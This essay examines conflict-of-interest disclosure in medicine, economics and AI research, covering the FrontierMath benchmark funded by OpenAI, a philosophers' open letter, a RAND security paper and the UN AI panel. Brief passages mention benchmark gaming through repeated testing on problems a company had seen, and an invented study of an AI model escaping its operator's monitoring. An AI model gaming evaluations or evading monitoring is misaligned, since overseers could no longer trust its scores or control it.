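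The evidence on prescribing is more encouraging. Massachusetts had its own disclosure law before the national one. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) compared doctors in counties on either side of the state's border and found that the law reduced prescriptions of statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics. Chao and Larkin (2022) studied the same law and, according to UCLA Anderson Review, found that doctors prescribed significantly fewer brand-name drugs in the two years after it took effect, with no matching rise in generics. Patients therefore probably received fewer drugs overall. Whether this was good for them depends on how many of the forgone prescriptions they needed.

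Researchers who examined the national law found a similar drop in new prescriptions for branded statins, concentrated among the third of physicians with the highest drug spending before the law. Their new branded prescriptions fell by 15%, which is hard to reconcile with UCLA Anderson Review's remark that heavy prescribers appear to be unaffected. The decline was steepest after companies had begun to report payments but before anyone could look them up, so patients could not have caused it. Doctors may have become more careful because they expected scrutiny, much as advisers in laboratory experiments turned down conflicts of interest that they would have to declare.

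Patients can use information about payments to choose a doctor only if they know about it, and they seem hardly to have noticed the database. A national survey followed the same people before and after the database opened, and two years later they showed no sign of knowing more about whether their own doctors took industry money.

Aaron Mitchell, a cancer doctor who has studied how payments relate to prescribing, suggested to MDedge that publishing the payments may even have had a perverse effect on physicians (*Greater Transparency of Oncologists' Pharma Relationships Needed*, 2024). This is one expert's suggestion, not a measured result.

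### Ties that authors leave out

A public record of payments makes it possible to check what researchers declare. Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2012) did this before the national database existed, in *Characteristics of physicians receiving large payments from pharmaceutical companies*. They compared what doctors declared in their articles with payments disclosed by seven drug companies and compiled by the news organisation ProPublica.

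In nutrition research, *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* examined 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. In 13 of them (42%), the authors had conflicts of interest that the article did not disclose. Most of the reviews contained no disclosure statement, so readers could not tell whether the authors had no conflicts or had not declared them.

The same 31 reviews show why the omissions matter. Of the 22 with at least one author tied to the food industry, four had results that favoured the drinks, but 18 had favourable conclusions. Of the nine without such ties, none had favourable results and one had a favourable conclusion. Anyone who read only the conclusions would have had good reason to want those ties declared. The sample is small and the subject narrow, so the 42% can't be generalised to medicine as a whole.

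Open Payments has also exposed peer reviewers' ties to industry. *Payments by Drug and Medical Device Manufacturers to US Peer Reviewers* reports that 59% of 1,962 US physicians who reviewed for four major medical journals accepted industry payments between 2020 and 2022. Most of the money was for research and went through institutions, but 54% of the reviewers received general payments, which exclude research funding. Half of that group received more than $7,600.

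### Doctors and invented drugs

Disclosure could still improve readers' judgment when they do see it. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) tested this in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, using invented drugs so that no doctor could already have an opinion about them. They approached 503 specialists in internal medicine, of whom 269 took part, and gave them short summaries of trials. The drugs were lampytinib for high blood fats, bondaglutaraz for diabetes and provasinab for angina.

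Each doctor read three trial summaries. The researchers varied the trial's rigor, using three levels, and its stated funder: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), one of the twelve largest drug companies, or none. Because they varied rigor and funder separately, they could tell whether doctors marked down company trials because of weak methods or because of who funded them.

Doctors had more confidence in more rigorous trials and were more willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. But at every level of rigour, they trusted trials less when a company had funded them. According to Barrios and colleagues' summary, doctors were half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had funded its trial as when the NIH had.

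It is harder to tell whether the doctors were right. Summaries of well-run company and public trials describe the same methods, and Cochrane found that sponsored studies generally pass the usual checks. *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, a post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, points out that readers cannot see everything that matters, such as withheld data, unpublished failures and ghostwritten articles. If these are more common in company research, it is rational to trust that research somewhat less. The post adds that nobody knows exactly how much less, and that public funders may have biases of their own.

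Other experiments suggest that doctors do not always react this way. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* describes a similar trial among Dutch psychiatrists, who read about a fictitious antipsychotic drug. Disclosing industry funding did not change how reliable or relevant they thought the results were, although as a group they were wary of the industry. Psychiatrists who saw company representatives or took company money found the trial more credible. A three-arm trial among general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, also found no evidence that funding or conflict-of-interest statements had a large effect on their confidence. Together, these experiments give little reason to expect that disclosure will consistently lower readers' trust, even within one profession.

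### Peer reviewers with real manuscripts

People who read three invented summaries in a row may guess what the researchers are looking for, and they know they are supposed to distrust company money. John and colleagues avoided this problem by running their experiment during a journal's normal peer review. Between June 2014 and January 2018, *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent 1,480 manuscripts out for review. Software randomly decided whether each manuscript's first reviewer would also receive the authors' declarations, then alternated between reviewers. For 888 manuscripts, the researchers could compare at least one reviewer who received the declarations with one who did not.

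Reviewers did not know who the authors were, and the editors did not know that a trial was under way. Each reviewer rated from 1 to 5 how desirable it was to publish the manuscript.

| | Reviewers with declarations | Reviewers without |
|---|---|---|
| All manuscripts | 2.74 | 2.70 |
| Manuscripts with a declared conflict | 2.96 | 2.85 |
| Manuscripts with no declared conflict | 2.62 | 2.62 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. When a paper had a conflict of interest, reviewers who knew about it rated the paper slightly more favorably, if anything. The trial would almost certainly have detected a difference of 0.4 points, the smallest that the journal's editors typically thought would change their decision.

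Of the reviewers who had received the declarations and answered a later survey, 78% remembered seeing them. Reviewers in general thought conflicts were important and were confident they could correct for them. But when John and colleagues asked what score they would have given if they had been in the other group, their answers averaged 2.67, almost identical to the 2.69 average of their real scores.

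One explanation is that the reviewers had neither instructions nor an accepted rule for using the information. They could have recommended rejection, looked harder at the methods or asked for another expert. John and colleagues suggest that editors could instead send papers with serious conflicts of interest to an additional reviewer or a specialist in methods.

Another possible explanation is that there was often little bias to correct. The form covered grants and support of any kind, so many declared "conflicts" were ordinary funding. Of the 525 manuscripts with a declared conflict, 115 had commercial funding and 140 had government funding. Reviewers who saw the declarations did not mark down the commercially funded papers either (2.88 with declarations, 2.85 without), but there were too few to rule out a modest effect. Reviewers may also have thought that a well-designed study is worth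 publishing whoever paid for it. The trial measured their opinion of the manuscript, not how far they believed its findings.

Experts who use published research do seem to discount it somewhat when it carries a declared conflict. Leuz and colleagues' *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work* found that family doctors' advisers were less likely to recommend medical articles with declared conflicts. According to Barrios and colleagues, the drop was between 7% and 16.5%, depending on how the researchers adjusted for article quality. When an author newly disclosed a conflict after a journal changed its policy, citations to that author's earlier work also fell. These findings come from real decisions, but it is harder to be sure that disclosure caused them, because conflicted and unconflicted articles may differ in other ways.

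### Disclosure in economics

Economists adopted disclosure much later than doctors. The *Review of Financial Studies* required it from 2006 and the American Economic Association's *American Economic Review* from 2012. The association asks authors to disclose financial support of at least $10,000 over the past three years, including consultancy fees, retainers and grants. They must also state whether an interested party provided their data.

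Barrios and colleagues read 1,280 of these statements, along with related files, for articles published between 2019 and 2023. They found a potential conflict in 39% of the journal's articles. The most common kind, in 21% of articles, was the use of data that its owner could refuse to share with other researchers. In 16%, an author worked for an organisation with a stake in the results. Most authors did not describe their data access terms in the disclosure statement, so the researchers had to find them in the files the journal requires for repeating an analysis.

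Those terms can matter more than a fee. Barrios and colleagues quote leaked Uber messages about an academic who had finished a paid study and wanted company data for an unpaid one. Some executives feared losing control of the message. A senior colleague reassured them that Uber could work with the academic on how to frame the study and "also decide what data we share with him". An honest declaration of payments would have left out this study, because Uber was not paying for it.

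Nobody has good figures on how many economists obey the rule, and economics has no public register of payments to check them against. When Barrios and colleagues surveyed economists, 78% of those who replied thought their own past disclosures had been adequate, but only 2% thought economists in general disclosed adequately, and another 43% thought they mostly did. At least some of the first group must overrate their own disclosures or underrate those of other economists. Barrios and colleagues suspect that the distrust comes from weak enforcement, since journals rarely punish authors for leaving something out. They also cite a *Wall Street Journal* investigation which found that some authors had deliberately concealed conflicts to stay credible with policymakers.

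Think tanks, which publish much of the research that officials read, have no equivalent of a journal's disclosure rule. US tax law generally lets charities keep their donors' names out of public filings, so a think tank decides for itself which funders to name and how precisely. If its donor list includes no AI company, readers can't tell from the list whether none gave money or the list is incomplete.

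### How much readers trust a conflicted economist

Barrios and colleagues surveyed 1,500 members of the US public and two groups of economists, leading researchers and the wider profession, to measure how readers respond to different conflicts of interest. Each person read nine short descriptions of findings, such as that chief executives are underpaid. They rated how much they believed each one, learned of a conflict, and reported how this changed their trust.

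Trust in the economics findings fell by about 30% on average. It fell by 34% among the public, 29% among ordinary economists and 25% among leading economists. The researchers also estimated a discount for each conflict, meaning how much less a conflicted paper should change a reader's mind than the same paper without the conflict.

| Disclosed conflict | Fall in trust | Estimated discount |
|---|---|---|
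| Data provider could review the paper before release | 52% | 58% |
| Author wanted a seat on a company board | 42% | 47% |
| Consultancy fees from an interested company | 40% | 41% |
| Research grant from an interested company | 34% | 35% |
| Private data that others could not obtain | 20% | 24% |
| Author had written a book with the same conclusion | 12% | 13% |

The amount of money made little difference to people's trust. A consultancy fee of $10,000 reduced trust by 37%, and a fee of $1 million reduced it by 44%. Control over the paper mattered more. Trust rose by 12% when a credit card company had supplied the data but given up its right to review the paper, even though the company still had a stake in the result. This suggests that when AI research depends on company access, readers would want to know who could change or block the paper.

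Economists were also more forgiving of conflicts in their own field. For a study of a trading strategy whose author had earned $1 million in consultancy fees, trust fell by 36% among economists who study industries but by only 15% among financial economists. For a study of supermarket mergers by a paid expert witness, trust fell by 39% among financial economists and by 23% among those who study industries. The specialists may know that such conflicts do little harm, but then it is odd that each group reached this conclusion only about its own field. AI researchers who judge one another's company ties could easily be just as lenient.

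The exact percentages are less reliable than the comparisons because people answered in words, and the researchers counted "somewhat" less trust as a fall of 20% and "seriously" less as 50%. Only 18% of the leading economists and 8% of the others replied. Most of the emails were sent in the name of Luigi Zingales, a team member who had already published work on economists' conflicts, and people who share his concern may have been more likely to answer. However, the economists and the public reacted almost identically to conflicts in science, where economists have no special stake. The survey also asked people directly how a conflict changed their trust, which makes the expected answer fairly obvious. John and colleagues' reviewers were not asked this, and they did not change their assessments.

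The discount depends on another uncertain number. If r is the fall in trust and λ (lambda) is the share of papers that readers already expect to be conflicted, then:

discount = r / (1 − λ(1 − r))

Readers who expect conflicts of interest trust a paper less even before a disclosure, so the fall in trust afterwards understates the full discount. The more conflicts they expect, the larger the understatement. Barrios and colleagues report in their summary that trust falls by 28%. If readers expect conflicts in 39% of papers, the share in the *American Economic Review*, the formula gives the headline discount of 39%. The discount would be 28% if readers expected no conflicts, and 66% if they expected them in 80% of papers. Critics writing in ProMarket accept the logic of the measure but think its assumptions need another look, especially the one about how many conflicts readers expect.

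### Working out the right discount

A survey can measure how much trust in an expert falls when a payment is declared, but it can't measure how much trust should fall, because that depends on how often the expert would have said the same thing if it were false.

Suppose an expert assesses new AI models and warns the public about those that seem dangerous. The expert warns about 90% of dangerous models and, by mistake, 10% of safe ones. A warning is nine times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, so it multiplies the odds of danger by 9. Now suppose the expert's funder likes alarming results, and the expert still warns about 90% of dangerous models but also 45% of safe ones. A warning then multiplies the odds by only 2.

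Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. The unbiased expert gives 90 correct warnings and 90 false ones, so a model that receives a warning has a 50% chance of being dangerous. The biased expert gives the same 90 correct warnings but 405 false ones, which lowers the chance to 18%. A reader who knows how large the bias is can correct for it exactly and still learn something from the warning, because 18% is higher than the 10% chance before any warning.

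A typical disclosure gives only the funder's name, so the reader doesn't know the expert's rate of false warnings. If the rate is 10%, the right estimate is 50%. If it is as high as 90%, the warning carries no information and the right estimate is still 10%. A reader who thinks it equally likely that the expert has no bias or a bias that raises the rate to 45% should settle on 27%, which is too low if the expert is unbiased and too high if not. Laboratory audiences discounted advice too little even when they knew how the adviser was paid, and even a careful reader can't work out the right discount from the funder's name alone.

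Economists have occasionally had enough data to estimate the size of a bias. Barrios and colleagues used a comparison of studies of quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds to stimulate the economy. Every paper with a central bank author found a significant effect on output, compared with half of the others. If the entire gap is bias, a reader who starts out undecided should be 94% confident in a positive finding from an independent author and 63% confident in one from a central banker. Readers who know only that 60% of the papers have a central bank author should be 76% confident. Learning that a particular paper has a central bank author should reduce their trust by about 16%. But central banks may also hire economists who already think the policy works, or who study it with better data. If their data is better, trust should fall by less.

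Medicine has far more data but the same difficulty. Suppose that half of all drugs work, and that independent trials favour 90% of those that work and 10% of those that don't. Half of the independent trials will then be favourable. Applying Cochrane's ratio of 1.27, 63.5% of sponsored trials will be favourable. If all the additional favourable results come from useless drugs, sponsored trials favour 37% of useless drugs, and a favourable result multiplies the odds that a drug works by 2.4 instead of 9. But if companies simply pick better drugs, so that 67% of the drugs they test work, the ratio is the same without any bias, and the right multiplier is still 9. The Cochrane review treats bias as at least part of the explanation, but its ratio is compatible with anything from no discount on sponsored results to a severe one.

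For AI risk, no one has a comparable ratio, and the bias could also run the other way. Suppose a company's scientists privately identify dangerous models as well as the unbiased expert does, but the company suppresses half of their warnings. The public then hears a warning about 45% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. A published warning still multiplies the odds of danger by 9, so it deserves no discount. But silence is now weaker evidence of safety. When the unbiased expert says nothing, the chance of danger falls from 10% to about 1%, but when the company's scientists say nothing, it falls only to 6%. In this case, the scientists' declared employer is a reason to discount their silence, not their warnings.

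## Conflict-of-interest statements in AI research

AI has no public register of payments like medicine's Open Payments, so readers depend on what researchers and their institutes choose to declare. In a prominent recent case, the contract kept the funder's name secret, and the people doing the work knew less than the funder did.

### FrontierMath and the company that held the answers

In November 2024 the nonprofit Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) of hundreds of original mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Scores on such tests influence forecasts of how fast AI will improve, and so of how soon it might become dangerous.

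A benchmark is less informative if a company has already seen the problems. The mathematicians who wrote problems for the FrontierMath benchmark therefore signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to discuss the problems by email or use online editors. A contractor on the project described these precautions in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. The contractor thought most contributors believed that the questions and answers would stay private and that only Epoch AI would run the test.

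OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the core of the FrontierMath benchmark. It could see both the problems and the solutions, as Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

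Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI in public. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that o3 scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI. The fifth, published on the day of the o3 announcement, included thanks to OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark" but did not disclose that the company owned the problems and had the solutions.

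Many contributors learned of the arrangement only from the LessWrong post or the reaction to it. Carina Hong, a Stanford mathematics doctoral student, asked six mathematicians who had done significant work on the benchmark. None of them had known that OpenAI would have exclusive access, and most weren't sure they would have contributed if they had, according to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025).

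Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access, and that Epoch AI should have refused to sign without the right to tell contributors. Some mathematicians had heard that an AI company was paying, but not which one. Epoch AI later acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell all of them this much, so the contract does not explain why many contributors did not know that an AI company was involved.

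Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Fortune (2025) quoted this assurance, along with Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, who called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". Several commenters on the LessWrong post thought the promise was too narrow, because a company could run many experimental models on the problems and keep whichever changes raised the score, without training on the answers.

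The obvious safeguard was a holdout set of problems that OpenAI had not seen. Besiroglu at first wrote as if one existed, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician said that his team was still developing it. Epoch AI then announced that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions for a set of 50 problems. The economist Paul Romer objected to this compromise in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* because he wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance.

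The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. The drop isn't good evidence that OpenAI misused its access. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that the higher score probably came from a version with more computing power than the one OpenAI released. The clearer harm was to the mathematicians, who had to decide whether to contribute without knowing who would own their work, and to readers who took o3's score for the result of an independent test. Disclosing the funding earlier would have helped only partly, because OpenAI's access to the solutions mattered more than its money.

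Epoch AI has since changed its practice. The FrontierMath web page now states that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. In *Our Funding*, Epoch AI promises to disclose all industry sponsorship of its research and all data-access agreements, and says that it invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares.

Epoch AI still discloses more about donors than about corporate clients. It gives an amount for nearly every large donation, so a reader who suspects philanthropists of biasing AI research can work out that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given about $48 million, or more than 95% of the listed total. Epoch AI lists three projects for OpenAI without giving amounts. One person on LessWrong who tried to work out the cost of FrontierMath could only narrow it down to between $400,000 and $2 million.

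### How many ties go undeclared

The FrontierMath arrangement became widely known because a contractor complained. To find out how often authors fail to disclose such arrangements, researchers need payment records from another source, but technology companies publish only partial ones.

In a 2025 article on industry influence, Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared the number of researchers Meta said it had funded with the number of papers acknowledging that funding. Meta's research blog named more than 1,000 people who had received awards or fellowships from the company through open competitions. In OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, the team found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. They had reason to expect more, since one funded researcher can write many papers. The gap suggests that authors leave out many ties, but it can't be used to calculate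 how often, because it compares people with papers and some recipients may have published nothing that the award supported.

The 2026 study of social media papers found that fewer than half of those with traceable ties declared them. This is better evidence because the study compares each paper with its own authors' records. It probably still misses private consultancies and informal gifts, which leave no public trace.

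*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences and found that about 10% of those published between 2018 and 2022 acknowledged industry funding. Gnewuch and Ruas describe their funding data as a lower bound because it comes mainly from acknowledgements. They also cite an earlier study, which found that 59% of the papers it examined on AI's ethical and social effects had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. The 59% figure covers a narrower subject and counts an author's ties even if no company funded the paper, so the gap between the two figures does not measure concealment. But a reader who looks only at who funded a paper could miss many such ties.

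Most of these omissions are probably not deliberate. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found several papers whose authors acknowledged company funding and then declared that they had no competing interests. Someone trying to hide the funding would be unlikely to mention it a few lines earlier. The researchers think many academics don't see how industry money could affect their work. They also found editors and peer reviewers who handled research relevant to companies that had given them substantial funding.

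Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose measures against both careless and deliberate nondisclosure. Journals would ask authors, reviewers and editors about their ties several times during publication, and would state clearly that past funding, joint work and special access to data count as ties. They would also audit old papers for missing declarations. An author who failed to disclose ties could face mandatory retraction, and a reviewer could lose the right to review. A database shared between journals would help people avoid honest mistakes. The proposals also ask reviewers to consider whether company scientists saw the results first, since a company could then quietly drop a study it disliked.

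### The philosophers' open letter

Many philosophers write about the ethics of AI, but their journals have had few rules on conflicts of interest. In July 2026, the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor, one of Bak-Coleman's co-authors, and Craig Callender asked for signatures on an open letter to change this. O'Connor and Callender (2026) explain in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* that philosophy used to attract little private money, but technology companies now pay for laboratories, fellowships and consultancies. In UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026), O'Connor dates most of this shift to the last five years.

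An open letter on conflicts of interest mainly requests that every philosophy journal require authors to declare any that could reasonably appear to relate to their research. *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* (Leiter, 2026) reprints the letter's list of examples. The financial ones are jobs, consultancies, grants and investments. The others include past affiliations, unpaid consulting, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies.

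About 170 people had signed when O'Connor and Callender wrote about the letter on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. Brian Leiter urged readers of his own blog to sign. Patrick Lin, who described himself as squarely among the people the letter was aimed at, said in a comment on the Daily Nous post that he had signed. A representative of *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, quickly replied that its editors would consider the letter before they reopened submissions the following month, but did not promise to adopt the policy.

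The most detailed criticism of the letter came from the philosopher Kumar (2026) in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*. He accepts the central request that authors declare industry funding, because it could affect which questions they raise and how seriously they take objections, and readers can't see those choices in a finished argument. But he thinks the letter goes too far in places.

Kumar argues that asking about close personal relationships is probably too broad. He is right about the wording, which could cover an old friend and would make public the private life of someone who had not written the paper. Yet a researcher whose husband owns shares in an AI company has nearly the same financial interest as one who owns them herself. Journals could ask only about partners, close relatives and members of the household, and let authors disclose these interests to the editor alone. One reader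 of the Daily Nous post suggested something similar, except that readers could request the details.

It is also hard to decide how much travel funding to disclose. Lin doubted that he could find out who had sponsored all his conference trips over 20 years. Callender replied that free trips to places like the Bahamas were among the best-known perks that drug companies gave doctors. Another commenter, J.P. Loo, proposed that each academic keep a public register of interests and refer to it in every paper. This would reduce paperwork and let readers see ties that seemed irrelevant when a paper came out but later became relevant.

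Kumar also considers it unfair to ask for retroactive disclosures, because authors would have to meet a standard that did not exist when they submitted their work. This would be a strong objection to punishing authors, but it is much weaker against inviting them to add a note, since people still read and cite old papers and a note need not imply wrongdoing. The objection also doesn't apply to the audits that Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose, which would cover journals that already had disclosure rules. For philosophy, a reasonable compromise would be to request notes only about major financial ties from the years just before publication, which authors can still check.

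Kumar says that a failure to disclose may warrant only a correction, not a retraction. This seems right for most papers. Journals normally retract a paper to warn readers not to rely on it, but an undeclared grant shows only a risk of bias. Readers can still examine a philosophical argument for themselves, though they depend more on the author's honesty when the paper reports an experiment. However, if the worst outcome is a short correction years later, an author who wants to hide a tie has little reason to disclose it. Editors could correct honest omissions and send the paper for a new review if the funder might have influenced the design. They could retract it if that review finds the results unreliable or if the author hid the funder's control on purpose.

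More broadly, Kumar complains that the letter ignores larger biases in the opposite direction. He argues that philosophers publish more easily and win more grants if they find problems with AI, and that academics resent a technology that disrupts their teaching and threatens their status. On this view, a few industry-funded enthusiasts would make the literature slightly less one-sided. He singles out the Mellon Foundation, a major funder of the humanities, which decided in 2020 to prioritise social justice in all its grants. He says that disclosing a Mellon grant to colleagues does little because most of them share the foundation's outlook.

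Callender replied that a small amount of biased work can do great harm, as when a handful of scientists helped cast doubt on climate change. This answers the claim that a minority of industry-funded authors can't matter, but not the claim that academics have their own reasons to criticise AI. Kumar gives no count to support his claim that the vast majority of AI ethics is negative, and the subject might attract criticism because the problems are real. Still, his argument is a good reason to apply the same rule to every outside funder, which he says the letter also recommends. He also declares his own funding from the PPE Research Consortium and the John Templeton Foundation.

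Some of the unease about disclosure is over what restrictions might follow. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, had no objection to declaring that work but asked whether journals would next refuse to review industry-funded papers. Callender answered that he and O'Connor were asking only for transparency. He added that there are options between disclosure and a ban, such as the special review the University of California requires before anyone accepts tobacco money.

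### RAND's statement on who could profit

Most declarations name a company without explaining why it matters, but *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) goes further. The paper, written under the conflict-of-interest policy of the research institute RAND, ranks ways to protect AI systems from theft, sabotage and misuse, based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts from industry, government and other fields.

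Three of the 12 authors work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, and two of them founded it and own shares. The disclosure statement lists the recommendations that could bring Irregular more business, including standards for red-teaming (simulated attacks that look for weaknesses) and protocols for auditing AI companies. It also discloses that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents. He worked on the paper while at RAND. The statement also lists the recommendations that could help his company, such as rules on what agents may do without permission.

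A reader can compare these lists with the rankings. Five of the ten priorities that the experts considered most important closely match recommendations that could benefit one of the two companies, as do at least two of the ten they considered most cost-effective. This overlap helps a sceptical reader decide which results to check, which the names of the employers alone would not. It does not mean that the authors skewed the results, since people often start companies to work on problems they think are important, and the outside experts may agree with them.

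The paper's reviewers received the full statement before they began. RAND asked them whether the methods could have favoured the authors with conflicts, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Gekker and colleagues justify this by citing research that reviewers become more critical when they know about conflicts. Their claim is too confident, because the large trial by John and colleagues at a medical journal found that declarations made no difference to reviewers' ratings. RAND's procedure may work better, since its reviewers had specific questions to answer and the medical reviewers had no instructions, but nobody has tested this.

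The statement omits the value of the shares and how much of either company's income might depend on the recommendations. Other authors work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells cybersecurity products, and for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. The statement does not discuss either organisation, though both could gain customers or grants if governments and companies adopted the paper's priorities.

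### A model statement

A better declaration would combine RAND's account of who could benefit with the facts about access that were missing from the FrontierMath paper. The researcher, company and charity in the example below are invented. Ana Reyes has estimated how often an unreleased AI model would escape its operator's monitoring.

> Corvane, which developed the model, reviewed the draft for 14 days before submission. Its contract allowed it to remove security details but not to change or block the conclusions. It removed two paragraphs on how to disable the monitoring. The Tessel Fund did not see the draft. Corvane gave Reyes free use of the model for six weeks, worth about $25,000 at its usual prices. It chose which version she tested, could have withdrawn access at any time, and saw the test results when she did. The Tessel Fund, a charity that aims to prevent AI catastrophes, paid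 Reyes's university $310,000 for this study. Corvane paid Reyes $40,000 for consultancy over the past three years, about 8% of her income. Reyes owns no shares in AI companies, but her husband works for Corvane and has share options worth about $150,000. A low estimate of the risk would help Corvane to sell the model and could raise the value of the options. A high estimate would support the Tessel Fund's case for more spending on safety, and Reyes plans to apply to it for another grant. Her recommendation that governments require outside testing could bring her more consultancy work.

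The statement describes control first because readers in Barrios and colleagues' survey cared more about a company's right to review a paper than about the size of a fee. It also reports payments as a share of income because $40,000 matters more to a student than to a wealthy professor. The last paragraph covers both high and low estimates so that readers can find the relevant interest whether they suspect companies of hiding risk or charities of exaggerating it.

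Even with this statement, readers would not know how much to adjust Reyes's estimate. It lists interests that could bias her in opposite directions, but does not show which of them, if any, influenced her. Readers also cannot check it. Corvane does not have to publish what it pays researchers, so if Reyes left out the consultancy, a journal's editors would probably never find out.

The statement also covers only the study that Corvane allowed. Suppose the company had turned down five other researchers because their earlier work was more critical, or had run the same test itself and kept an alarming result secret. Reyes could honestly complete every line of the statement without knowing either fact.

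A researcher can publish a conflict-of-interest statement only if her contract allows it. Epoch AI agreed to keep OpenAI's role confidential before most of the mathematicians could object, and they had already written the problems by the time it could name the company. Researchers would need to agree on the statement's wording with the funder before accepting money or access, and refuse any contract that forbids them to tell contributors and readers who is paying and what the funder can see.

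## Declarations of interest on the UN's scientific panel on AI

A declaration in a journal covers one study, which readers can compare with others. Conflicts of interest could matter more on a panel that summarises a whole field for governments, because officials may read its summary instead of the research. The United Nations appointed such a panel on AI in February 2026, and by the end of September a group of academics and a newspaper had challenged its independence.

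### How the UN chose 40 experts

Governments agreed in 2024 to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set the panel's rules by adopting resolution A/RES/79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms "in their personal capacity", not as representatives of an employer or a government. Each year they summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, without recommending policies.

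According to the UN's *FAQ*, an open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Inquirer reported that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed 40 names, and the General Assembly appointed them. The resolution bars UN employees from the panel, but not people who work for AI companies, and allows at most two members with the same nationality or affiliation.

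At least six members work for companies that develop or use AI, according to the UN's *Panel Members*. Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. The others are Salesforce's chief scientist, a co-founder of Multiverse Computing, and a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank. Most of the remaining members are academics, though several have also founded companies. The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI.

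Conflicts of interest came up on the day of the appointments. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that Ukraine's representative objected to the Russian nominee, partly because he was said to manage a leading state-owned bank. The UN's list describes his job more narrowly, as being in charge of "human-centric AI" at Sberbank. The United States objected to the whole panel and complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen it.

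### What members and donors must disclose

The resolution requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest when nominated and members to keep doing so throughout their term. It covers financial, professional and personal interests that may affect impartiality, so it would include a consultancy fee as well as a member's wish to protect a theory or help a friend. But it does not name anyone to review the declarations or require the UN to publish them. It also does not specify when a member should stand aside or what happens to one who leaves something out.

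Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains this vagueness in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel, so they settled for a loose text that did not establish how the panel would get its rules of procedure. In the intergovernmental expert bodies on climate change and biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. This gives the rules more authority but also gives governments more control over the scientists.

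The resolution is stricter about donations, which must be public. It asks the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources, and encourages states, companies, foundations and others to contribute voluntarily. An AI company could therefore pay for members' travel if it did so openly. The donors named so far are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry.

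### The criticism from Umeå University

The panel released its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. A UN press release (2026) described the members as "independent of any government, company or institution". A week later, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the panel had not shown this. They added that they had no evidence that anyone had captured the panel and that they did not doubt its members' integrity.

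They point out that the report names the donors without stating how much each gave, whether it gave money or help in kind, or what conditions it set. These details matter because a donor who covers most of the panel's costs could seriously harm it by withdrawing, while one who pays for a few flights could not. The omission is also hard to reconcile with the resolution, since a contribution is hardly public if outsiders don't know its size.

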